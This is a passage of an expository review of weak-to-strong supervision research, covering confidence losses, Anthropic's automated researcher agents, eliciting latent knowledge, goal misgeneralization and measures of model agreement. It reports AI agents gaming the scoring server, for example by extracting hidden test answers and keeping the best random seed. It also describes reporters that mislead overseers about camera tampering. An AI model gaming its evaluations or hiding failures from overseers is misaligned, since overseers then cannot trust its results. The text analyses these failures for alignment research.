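target = (1 − α) × teacher's probability + α × student's current answer

The student's current answer counts as 1 if its probability for "yes" is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold is adjusted so that half the examples in each batch fall above it and half below. The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

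Suppose α has reached 0.75, the student answers "yes" and the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 10%. The target for "yes" is then 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 1 = 77.5%. Even if the teacher were certain of "no", the target would be 75%. From this point on, a weak label can make the target less confident but can't reverse the student's answer. The teacher has most of its influence early, while α is small, and after that training mainly strengthens the answers the student already gives.

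The effect was largest when the smallest teacher was paired with the largest student, where median PGR on the language tasks rose from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. On many datasets the student recovered almost the whole gap. Students agreed with their teacher less, mostly because they shared fewer of its errors. In a few cases the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with the teacher whose labels it had trained on. Students also lost less accuracy when they were trained too long.

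The confidence loss made smaller students slightly worse, and it had little effect or did harm when teacher and student were close in ability. It also requires knowing roughly how common each answer is, and Burns and colleagues consider the threshold practical only for tasks with few possible answers, which rules out writing text. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, repeated the experiment with a Qwen model of half a billion parameters teaching a Llama model of 8 billion. Students beat their teachers on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21, but the average gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). The original results also showed little effect at that size.

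The extra loss term rewards confidence, so it strengthens confident mistakes as much as confident corrections. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) warns that strong models can become confidently wrong on the examples a weak model understands least. The extra term doesn't protect against this, because the weak label is the only outside information and the student has learned to discount it.

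### Errors that are easy to imitate

How far a student can improve on its teacher depends only partly on the teacher's accuracy. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues kept the accuracy of the labels fixed and changed which ones were wrong. They trained simple classifiers as teacher and student, using features from a model's internal activations on a set of science questions. The student had all of the teacher's features and more, so it could reproduce the teacher exactly. It copied the teacher closely and gained little accuracy.

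They then made labels of the same accuracy by flipping correct answers at random. Students became much more accurate than these labels, because the errors had no pattern to learn. Finally, they added random errors to the labels of a teacher that used 300 features. The student ended up about as accurate as the teacher had been before the noise, because training had removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

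In their most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by adding the weak teacher's answer to every question, worded as somebody's opinion. With ordinary training, average PGR dropped from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, PGR was 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks. A capable language model may be able to guess how a person would answer a question almost as easily as it can read that person's answer in the prompt. If so, results with small teachers would greatly overstate how well human labels would work.

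People may also make most of their errors on the hardest questions. To simulate an overseer who can judge only easy questions, Burns and colleagues trained models on correct answers to easy chess puzzles. The models improved on puzzles in general, but on hard puzzles (rated above 2000), where people would most need their help, they did no better than untrained models and sometimes slightly worse.

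### How much pretraining contributes

One way to rule out memorized answers is to use a student that has never seen any. Burns and colleagues did this with DINO models, which learn from photographs without labels. The teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students learned only a final linear layer on top of DINO's features:

| Student | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
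|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| DINO, ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

So students can outperform a weak teacher without having seen the answers in pretraining. This is reassuring for image classification, but it is little evidence about knowledge that no person has, since people can label photographs of animals well.

Pretraining still seems necessary for language models to outperform weaker teachers. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 154 versions of a Pythia model and 317 of an OLMo model, saved at different points in pretraining. Each learned from a smaller model to predict which responses people find more helpful or more harmless. Only the later versions beat their teachers, and their accuracy eventually leveled off. Success also correlated with how easily a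 linear classifier could read the right answer from the pretrained model's activations. These results fit the idea that pretraining builds useful features, but the models may also have seen similar comparisons during pretraining.

If the student can already do the task, the labels may do little more than identify it. Burns and colleagues found that for their largest models, putting five weakly labeled examples in the prompt worked about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses no human labels. Its method searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and where the model can predict each one well from the others. Models trained this way matched or outperformed models trained with human supervision on a variety of tasks.

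*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that weak supervision is much less effective when the test data differ from the training data, and that the strong model sometimes ends up worse than the weak model that supervised it. People overseeing a system more capable than themselves would face this problem constantly, because they can label only the cases they can judge.

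### A search by AI agents

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which AI agents searched for better training methods. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a way to train models, a forum for sharing results and a server that returned the PGR of any set of predictions. The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The agents worked mainly on chat preferences, where the model chooses the better of two responses. Wen and colleagues reserved two other tasks, checking math solutions and checking computer programs, to test whether the methods worked elsewhere. Each task also had test data that was harder than the training data or came from a different source.

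Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR on chat preferences was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, using a total of 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000. When the agents weren't each given a different starting suggestion, they soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

The 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated because it is the best of many attempts on the same test data. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this data effectively served for tuning as well as testing.

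### Two rules for overruling a weak label

Wen and colleagues describe five of the discovered methods in detail, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93, but not the one that reached 0.97. The two below scored highest of the five, and both use the strong model's own judgments to decide which weak labels to trust.

The method with a PGR of 0.78 treats the weak label as evidence from an unreliable witness. Before any fine-tuning, it asks the strong model which response is better, using several wordings and both orders of the responses. The average answer gives a starting probability, and the spread shows how stable that answer is. The method then estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of comparison, based on the teacher's confidence and on how clearly the strong model agrees or disagrees. Bayes' rule combines the two. If the teacher prefers response A, then

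odds that A is better = strong model's odds for A × (chance the teacher picks A when A is better) / (chance it picks A when B is better)

For example, suppose the teacher picks A, and its reliability is the same whichever response is better. The new probability that A is better would be:

| Strong model's probability for A | If the teacher is 70% reliable | If the teacher is 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|
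| 50% | 70% | 90% |
| 25% | 44% | 75% |
| 5% | 11% | 32% |

The method rejects a teacher's label when the new probability that it is right falls below 50%. For a 70% reliable label, this happens when the strong model gives it less than a 30% chance of being right, and for a 90% reliable label, less than 10%. The student trains on the new probabilities, and the method then repeats the estimate twice using the student's improved predictions. Because the method uses no known correct answers, its estimate of the teacher's reliability depends on the strong model's predictions and may be too high where the two models make the same mistakes.

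The method with a PGR of 0.93 starts from the strong model's internal activations:

1. It uses *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which looks for a direction in the activations along which a claim and its opposite get confident and opposite scores. This takes no labels.
2. CCS can't determine which end of the direction means "better", so the method picks the end that agrees with most of the weak labels.
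3. If CCS and the weak label agree on an example, the example gets a weight equal to the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, the method takes the lower confidence and multiplies it by a small number. The student then trains briefly on examples drawn according to these weights.
4. The method makes small random changes to the student's trainable weights and tries them on 200 unlabeled examples. It moves toward the changes that make the student more confident and more consistent when the two responses trade places.
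5. It repeats all this from 16 random starting points and averages the predictions, leaving out the most extreme ones.

This method rarely uses a disputed label and doesn't reverse one. The result of step 4 depends on the student's own consistency. If the student gives A a 90% chance of being better whether A comes first or second, it scores 1 for consistency and 0.8 for confidence, for a product of 0.8. If it gives 90% to whichever response comes first, its consistency falls to 0.2 and the product to 0.16.

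A student that always preferred the longer response would be perfectly consistent too. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that CCS and several other methods tended to pick up whichever feature of the data stood out most to the model. When the task was to judge the factual accuracy of political statements, most methods sorted them by political leaning. Adding a character who agreed with one of two math solutions also made the methods less accurate. What people believe could stand out in the same way. Step 2 wouldn't catch this if the weak labels came from people, because most of those labels would match what people believe.

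### How far the gains carried over

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same project, gives the results on the other two tasks. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, and the coding result was still twice what the researchers' own tuning had achieved. The second-best method reached 0.75 on math but made performance worse on coding. It relied heavily on the answers the strong model gave before fine-tuning, which were much poorer for code. The researchers adjusted settings for the new tasks but did not change the methods, so these figures are better evidence of a general improvement than the 0.97.

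The agents also found many ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On math, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and had the student choose it without using the teacher. On coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also grouped programs by which language model had probably written them, since some models were right more often. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored best. Others extracted correct test answers from the scoring server by changing a single prediction and checking whether PGR went up.

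Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Testing on data from a different source didn't expose all of them, because shortcuts that worked on the math and coding training data often worked on the harder test data too. A high PGR therefore doesn't guarantee that the student learned anything from its teacher or used its own knowledge.

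Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which chat responses people found helpful. The score rose by 0.5 points, within the noise. Anthropic's shorter account calls the method the agents' most effective, but the technical post identifies it as the witness method, which had a PGR of 0.78. The researchers attribute the result to Sonnet's weak preferences between the responses when it had to choose in a single token. A strong model with no clear preference leaves the teacher's label unchanged (see the first row of the table above), so the method becomes little more than ordinary training on weak labels. Letting the model reason before it chose might have produced clearer preferences, but the researchers hadn't tried this.

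Two later studies help show whether such gains generalize. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) filtered out unreliable weak labels, and the resulting students matched, and sometimes beat, students trained on correct answers in several domains. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had newer agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception and flattery, without using weak-to-strong training. They excluded the 2.4% of 1,601 runs in which they found cheating. The agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once, and their top method for each problem also improved results on a benchmark they had never seen. When they tuned on a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize. These results support a recommendation that Wen and colleagues had made after the first project,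 to let agents tune on several datasets and judge their methods on entirely new ones. But Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems that existing benchmarks can score, and overseeing more capable systems is difficult because such scores may not exist.

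## Two ways to learn the wrong thing from an overseer

When a task has no score to train on, an overseer can train a model only on their own judgment, and the model can learn the wrong thing in two opposite ways. It may learn to predict what the overseer would say, including the overseer's mistakes. Or it may learn some other rule that gives the same answers as the overseer during training but different ones later. Both can happen even when every training label is correct and the model matches all of them.

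### Learning to predict the overseer

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem using the example of a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's defenses. Part of the system, the *predictor*, uses the current camera picture and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show afterwards. The system searches for a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. A sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake, or feeds the camera a false picture, would look just as good as one that keeps the diamond safe.

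If the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief has taken the real one, its internal computation must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues call this *latent knowledge*. To get the system to report it, they add a *reporter*, a second output that draws on the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Because people can't label cases they don't understand, Christiano and colleagues train the reporter on easy cases, where any tampering is obvious, and hope it will also answer correctly in the hard ones.

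Training could produce either of two reporters. The *direct translator* puts what the predictor has computed into terms people use. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the points that contain the diamond and checks whether they are in the room. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video to infer what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

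| Case | Where the diamond is | What a person concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | In the room | In the room | In the room | In the room |
| Theft in full view of the camera | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Theft behind a faked camera picture | Gone | In the room | Gone | In the room |

The training data contain only cases like those in the top two rows. Both reporters give the same answers in those cases, so they have the same loss and the labels don't favor the translator.

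Mistakes in the labels would favor the simulator. Suppose a well-made fake fools people in 10 of 1,000 training cases. A perfect human simulator copies its overseer exactly, so it would still match all 1,000 labels, while the translator would match only 990.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for solutions to this problem, describe a proposal to reward reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. In the example, two worlds produce identical camera pictures, but the diamond is safe in one, while in the other a thief has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. The pictures are the same, so the simulator has to give the same answers in both worlds. But to reward the right answers, someone has to find out which world is which without relying on the camera.

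Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that direct translation is the most natural way to answer, since the predictor already models the situation, and they don't claim that training would usually produce the simulator. But they want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any proposal for which they can describe a plausible situation where it fails. Their counterexamples show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but give little evidence of how often it would fail.

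### A remedy and its counterexample

One proposal is to get better labels by having a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool the people who are watching. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could discover. The operator thinks of three and uses one of them to fake the picture. An observer thinks of three others, finds no sign that anyone has used them, and concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator knows it isn't and labels the case "gone". A reporter that simulates the observer gets this case wrong and the direct translator gets it right, so training on this label favors the translator.

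The counterexample is a simulator that reasons more thoroughly than any real observer. It checks for all 100 flaws, finds that the operator used flaw 9, and answers "gone". It matches the operator's labels as well as the translator does, but it reasons only with concepts that people have. If the AI system later fakes the picture with a transistor effect that nobody knows about, this simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

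Christiano and colleagues then suppose that AI assistants teach people more about the world, so that the operator can use and label more advanced tricks. The same objection applies if the predictor knows something that people don't understand even with this help.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalizing complicated reporters. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while a translator only has to connect human concepts to the predictor's, so the penalty might select the translator. But the translator may grow more complicated as the predictor does. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, even finding the people in a room could take a long calculation. The simulator stays the same size, because human reasoning doesn't change as the predictor grows. Beyond some point the simulator may be simpler than the translator, so the penalty could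 stop working just as systems become much more capable than their overseers.

The two reporters can give identical answers throughout training, so telling them apart may require looking at how they compute those answers. This is now the main work of the Alignment Research Center, where the vault example comes from. Its executive director's post *returning to arc* describes a plan to find mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do and use them to detect misalignment.

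### Simulating a better evaluator

Real language models' outputs can also differ from what the models represent internally. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites experiments in which simple classifiers recovered correct answers from a model's activations even when its output was wrong.

A model may learn to predict its evaluator anyway, and Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried to make use of this in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. During training, they told the model how reliable its evaluator was. Afterwards, they told it that the evaluator was more reliable than any it had seen. In one experiment, a user proposed an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and the model had to say whether it was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, and accepting it earned s, the evaluator's suggestibility. During training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the prompt described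 it. For the test, they set s to zero in the prompt.

On average, the model accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for models trained on the same rewards without a description of the evaluator. Its average accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5%. But results varied widely across the nine training runs. In six, the model learned to adjust to the evaluator, and in the other three it kept agreeing with the user.

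The test was also easier than the vault problem. Whenever s was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer earned more than accepting it, so the model's training included evaluators who favored the truth. In the vault problem, nobody can provide training examples in which an evaluator detects tampering that humans can't understand.

### Learning a different rule

A student can also match correct labels by following a rule that has little to do with what the overseer wanted. Langosco, Koch and colleagues studied this in agents that learn by trial and error from rewards, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They define *goal misgeneralization* as a failure in which an agent in a new situation still acts competently but appears to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. An agent that gets stuck or moves at random has failed differently, by losing its capabilities.

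*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the definition to any kind of learning. The definition applies when a model is capable of the intended task in the new situation, perhaps after a little tuning, but its behavior there fits a different goal. "Goal" only describes the behavior, so the model needn't represent the goal internally or want anything.

The best-known example comes from a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and none for anything else. In Langosco and colleagues' training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they tested the agent on levels with the coin in random places, it generally ignored the coin and ran skillfully to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same points on every training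 level, so the rewards could not distinguish them, just as the labels could not distinguish the two reporters.

The same behavior would also fit the rule "go to the wall." To test this, Langosco and colleagues built levels where the agent could pass through the wall at the end. The agent kept running right and went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. But its critic, the component that estimates how much reward is still to come, gave the highest values just before the wall. The critic and the part of the agent that chose its actions had learned different rules, neither of which was about the coin.

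A score alone can make this failure look like partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could come from better skill at avoiding monsters and lava. When the agent got the coin, the coin was probably just in its path. The paper reports that the agent didn't seek out the coin and kept moving right, past it.

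Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. This worked because going right often earned nothing in those levels. A few exceptions don't always help so much. In a maze game where the agent had to find cheese, they placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner. The agent kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large.

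This remedy also requires the designers to think of the wrong rule and to know the right answer in the cases that would expose it. They could move the coin because they knew where it was. In the vault example, the cases that would expose a human simulator are the ones people can't label. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a more general approach, training the agent to do well in the situations where it falls furthest short of the best possible result, rather than to do well on average. The first results are promising, but current versions don't prevent the failure in every case.

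### When copying is the wrong rule

Shah and colleagues give an example that connects the two failures. An agent had to visit colored spheres in a particular order, which it didn't know at the start. During training, a partner visited them in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced this partner with one that always took a wrong order. The agent kept following and collecting penalties, even though it could observe them. It still moved skillfully around obstacles, so it had kept its capabilities. When the researchers instead flipped its view upside down, it got stuck.

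The training rewards were all correct, since only the right order earned them, but the agent learned to copy its partner, which happened to produce that order. A human simulator trained on correct labels also fits Shah and colleagues' definition, because it competently predicts people's opinions when the overseer wanted facts. On new inputs, the simulator keeps giving the overseer's answers even when they are wrong, whereas the coin agent stops doing what the overseer wants, although the overseer is still right.

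### The coin experiment with language models

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, ran an experiment much like the coin experiment. They turned 1,266 school math problems into multiple-choice questions and always put the correct answer at option A. They then trained language models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for choosing the correct option. A model could earn the reward by solving the problem or by always choosing A. They also trained control models on the same questions with the options shuffled. The test used 135 new questions, also with shuffled options.

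A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters was about 67% accurate after the shuffled training. After training with every correct answer at A, it chose A on 99% of test questions and was about 26% accurate, close to the 25% expected from chance. The accuracy of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters fell from 82% to 31%. Larger Qwen models kept most of their accuracy, but size alone can't explain the difference, because the Llama model was bigger than some models that lost less.

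Some of the models could still do the math. In one problem, a model had to work out how much more one juice box cost than another. It correctly calculated $11 − $9 = $2, which was option D, and then answered A. An AI judge found correct reasoning followed by a wrong choice in 66% of the test answers from this model, a Qwen with 3 billion parameters. A stricter check, which compared only the final number in the reasoning with the correct one, put the rate at 19%. The true rate is uncertain, but the controls showed this pattern much less often on both measures. In these cases the model could still solve the problem but didn't choose the answer it had worked out, which distinguishes goal misgeneralization from a loss of ability.

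The rule also carried over to questions outside mathematics. On 50 questions about subjects such as biology and logic, the smaller Qwen model chose A 72% to 80% of the time, compared with 24% to 32% for its controls. Mishra and colleagues also asked it to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. It chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when that was option A, but never when it was option B. An overseer who saw only the first version might conclude that the math training had made the model malicious, when it had only learned to prefer option A. Another 200 steps of training with shuffled options reduced the 84% rate only to 70%.

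Mishra and colleagues made the wrong rule unusually easy to learn. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) went further and deliberately taught it to the model. They first fine-tuned a small Gemma model to answer questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions marked "Distribution: A" correctly and refused those marked "Distribution: B", and "Bob" did the opposite. The model played each about half the time. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions marked A. Accuracy on these rose from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on otherwise identical questions marked B fell from 40% to zero.

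They explain this by treating the model as a weighted mixture of characters. If character i has weight wᵢ and earns an average reward of rᵢ on the training questions, the model's average reward is

average reward = Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ

Training raises the average by giving more weight to the characters with the highest rᵢ. The formula doesn't include what a character does on other questions, so training doesn't select for it. Another experiment used six kinds of task and a model built so that it could be trained on three of them and would then refuse the other three. The experiments show that such a model can exist, but not that ordinary training produces one.

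### Errors where the overseer cannot see

An overseer who could test only those three tasks would see a model steadily improve. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar pattern that nobody had deliberately created. They asked whether a strong model trained by a weaker one would behave well where the weak model had the relevant knowledge and badly where it did not.

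The models had to choose the more harmless of two responses to a user. A weak teacher learned from 4,000 correct answers, then labeled 4,000 more examples for a stronger student. One version of the student learned from these labels alone. Another also had a competing goal. In one set of experiments, this goal came from 4,000 examples of people choosing the more helpful response, which is sometimes the more harmful one. In another, an extra term in the loss rewarded the student whenever it chose the more harmful response.

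Yang and colleagues then looked at the answers the competing goal had cost, meaning those that the first version of the student got right and the second got wrong. To establish what each model knew, they trained a copy of it on correct answers. They counted an example as known if the copy gave the right answer a probability of at least 75%. Their *deception score* is the share of lost answers that only the strong model knew:

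deception score = lost answers known to the strong model but not the weak one / all lost answers

If the competing goal caused the student to get 100 answers wrong and 30 of them were in this group, the score would be 0.3. When the models were trained to score responses, all the deception scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 with the weakest teacher. The score rose as the gap between teacher and student widened. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models directly on the teacher's preferences, without its probabilities, and in further tests with Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters. Adding an intermediate model between teacher and student, as Burns and colleagues had done on chess, lowered the score somewhat. Training only on labels where the teacher was right and confident did not reliably help.

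The score would be positive even if the competing goal caused errors at random. If 40% of the test examples were known only to the strong model, for instance, the expected score would be 0.4. A stronger student also knows more that its teacher doesn't, so the expected score rises with the gap between them. To account for this, Yang and colleagues compared the score with the share of examples known only to the student, for one of their teachers. The score grew faster than that share, and they concluded that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive.

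A simpler explanation is that a competing goal most easily changes the answers the student is least certain about. When a student is trained on a weak model's labels, those are likely to be the answers on which the weak model was uncertain or inconsistent. Yang and colleagues' own example, in which a user asks how to steal electricity, fits this well. The weak model gave the harmless response a probability of 43%, and the strong model trained on correct answers gave it 99%. The student trained on weak labels alone gave it only 53%, barely getting the answer right. Adding the helpfulness examples lowered this to 30%.

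That fall is a change of about 0.97 in log-odds. The same change would lower the probability a student gives the right answer from 90% to 77%, and its answer would still be right. An equal shift in log-odds on every answer could therefore produce errors mainly where the teacher didn't know the answer, even if the student had learned nothing about what its teacher knew. The extra loss term is even more selective, because it acts only on examples the student is already getting wrong.

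One could test this explanation by comparing answers on which the first version of the student was equally confident. If the student still lost more answers to the competing goal where the teacher lacked knowledge, the student's uncertainty couldn't be the whole reason. Yang and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so some of the differences between pairs of models may be due to chance.

"Deception" is therefore too strong a word for what Yang and colleagues measured. Deceiving people means getting them to believe something false, usually on purpose. The score counts where errors occur and gives no evidence about beliefs or purposes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, since they could not separate deception from the effect of the teacher's wrong labels when there was no competing goal. A related score in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* doesn't require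 intent either. It counts the strong model's confident errors where the weak model is unsure.

The choice of word affects how others read the result. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), a paper on monitoring language models as they negotiate, cites the result as a sign that a gap in intelligence encourages deceptive behavior. "Blind-spot errors" would describe it more accurately. Such errors are dangerous whatever their cause, because the overseer is unlikely to notice them.

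### Four outcomes

On any new input where the overseer has an answer, a student can copy that answer or depart from it, and be right or wrong either way:

| Outcome | Example | What the overseer observes |
|---|---|---|
| Copies, rightly | A thief takes the diamond in full view. The overseer and the reporter both say it is gone. | The student agrees and appears to be right. |
| Copies, wrongly (shared error) | A thief fakes the camera picture and takes the diamond. The overseer and the reporter both say it is in the room. | The student agrees and appears to be right. |
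| Departs, rightly (correction) | A thief fakes the camera picture and takes the diamond. The overseer says it is in the room, and the reporter says it is gone. | The student disagrees and appears to be wrong. |
| Departs, wrongly | The answer to a math problem is D, and the overseer says so. The student chooses A. | The student disagrees and appears to be wrong. |

The overseer can't distinguish the two kinds of copying from each other, or the two kinds of departure. A human simulator that has missed a theft looks like a reliable reporter, and a direct translator that has detected one looks as mistaken as a model that always chooses A. If the overseer treated every disagreement as the student's mistake and trained it away, the direct translator would learn to behave like the human simulator.

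## What agreement and disagreement show without trusted answers

An overseer without trusted answers can still compare the student's answers with the teacher's, but the comparison may not show which is right. In the earlier example of the misfit theorem, the student dropped a component of size 4 from its teacher's predictions. Dropping it lowered the squared error by 16 if the component was teacher error and raised it by 16 if the component was part of the truth. The unlabeled data were identical in both cases.

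### What the unlabeled data leave out

With w for the teacher's predictions, s for the student's and g for the correct answers, as before, the student's improvement over its teacher is

‖w − g‖² − ‖s − g‖² = ‖w‖² − ‖s‖² − 2⟨g, w − s⟩

The first two terms on the right are the average squares of the two models' predictions, which the overseer can compute from unlabeled inputs. The third depends on the correct answers only through one number, which measures how closely they line up with w − s, the part of the teacher's predictions that the student dropped. If the truth has a component of size c in the dropped direction, the improvement in the example is 16 − 8c. This is +16 when c is 0, zero when c is 2 and −16 when c is 4, so the student improves on the teacher if less than half of what it dropped was correct.

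Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, worked out what information an overseer lacks when training a student on a weighted mixture of several teachers' labels. The overseer may want to know whether the student will be more accurate than the mixture, and which weights would produce the best student. Whether the student improves on the mixture depends on the truth in the directions it drops, while the best weights depend on the truth in the directions where students of different teachers differ. If the student fits its labels as closely as its features allow, these two sets of directions don't overlap. An overseer who somehow learned that the student could express the truth would then know exactly how much the student improves on any mixture, but might still not know which mixture to use.

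The main example has two possible worlds. Every input has three features, u, v and z, each randomly +1 or −1. A student can use u and z but not v. Teacher 1 predicts 2u + z + v and teacher 2 predicts −2u + z − v, so their students learn 2u + z and −2u + z. The correct answer is u/2 + v in one world and −u/2 − v in the other.

| | Truth is u/2 + v | Truth is −u/2 − v |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error of teacher 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
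| Squared error of its student | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Squared error of teacher 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Squared error of its student | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Best weight for teacher 1 | 5/8 | 3/8 |

Training on teacher 1's labels hurts in one world and helps in the other, but the unlabeled data are the same in both. Any procedure that guesses whether it will help or hurt must therefore be wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds, no matter how much unlabeled data it has or how many students it trains. Some decisions are still safe, such as training a student on an equal mixture, which gives an error of 2.25 in both worlds, compared with 2 for the best mixture and 3.25 for the better teacher.

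Comparing the teachers doesn't supply the missing information. If the truth were different by some amount, every teacher's error would change by that amount, but their labels and disagreements would stay the same. Disagreements therefore show how the teachers' errors differ, but not the error they all share. Knowing each teacher's accuracy may not be enough either. Li and Cai describe another pair of worlds in which both teachers always have a squared error of 5 and the overseer knows exactly how they were trained. Even so, Teacher 1's student does better than Teacher 1 by 1/6 in one world and worse by 2.5 in the other.

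The results about mixtures assume squared error and a linear student. A student is linear if training it on the average of two teachers' labels gives the average of the students trained on each teacher's labels separately. This is true of a final layer trained on fixed features, if the training settings don't depend on the labels, but it generally isn't true when training changes the whole network. All the paper's experiments use synthetic data. The basic limit applies even to students that aren't linear, because changing the truth while keeping the labels the same would leave every prediction unchanged.

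An assumption from outside the data can supply the missing information. In the opening example, an overseer who had good reason to think that c was below 2 could be sure of an improvement without labeling anything. Overseers can also measure several signals that become useful when each is paired with its own assumption about how models go wrong.

### Two models with the same mistakes

Agreement between two models is strong evidence that their shared answer is right if their errors are independent. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, with independent errors spread evenly over the wrong options. They agree on about 65% of questions, and 98% of the answers they agree on are right. If both models instead give the same wrong answer to 10% of the questions and err independently on the rest, with each still 80% accurate overall, they agree on 81% of questions,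 but only 87% of those answers are right. An overseer would be wrong to trust the second pair more because it agrees more often.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* introduces a measure of this overlap, called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. It starts with how often two models would agree if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities:

observed agreement = average over questions of Σₒ p₁(o) × p₂(o)

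Here o runs over the possible answers. The next step is to work out how often two independent models would agree. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer, and every question has n options, then

expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(n − 1)

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and a higher value means their mistakes overlap more. Unlike error consistency, an older measure, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as disagreement.

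An overseer can compute the observed agreement without knowing any answers, but not a₁ and a₂. In the earlier example with 1,000 inputs, where the teacher was 80% accurate and the student agreed with it on 85%, CAPA depends heavily on the student's accuracy. If each question had four options and both models were certain of their answers, CAPA would be 0.37 for a student with 95% accuracy, 0.54 for one with 83% and 0.67 for one with 65%. To use CAPA on new questions, the overseer has to measure it on questions with known answers and assume that the overlap stays about the same.

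Under that assumption, CAPA can help an overseer choose a teacher. The researchers paired four weak models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three strong ones of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each pair on 15 of the language tasks that Burns and colleagues used. Before training, the strong models were 75.1% accurate on average and their teachers 79.2%. The strong models reached 82.5% when trained on the weak models' labels and 86.3% when trained on correct answers. They improved more on tasks where their mistakes had initially overlapped less with the teacher's, and the correlation between CAPA and improvement was −0.85.

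Much of that correlation comes from differences in accuracy. A student that starts out much less accurate than its teacher has more to gain and also tends to make different mistakes. After the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation was still statistically significant at −0.35, but it left most of the variation unexplained.

They also looked for knowledge the student had acquired from its teacher. On questions that the teacher got right and a strong model trained on correct answers got wrong, the weakly trained student was right 42.2% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the teacher's knowledge. That is probably part of the explanation, but a second strong model trained on correct answers would also get some of these questions right, because no two training runs produce exactly the same errors. Without that second model's score for comparison, we can't tell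 how much the teacher contributed.

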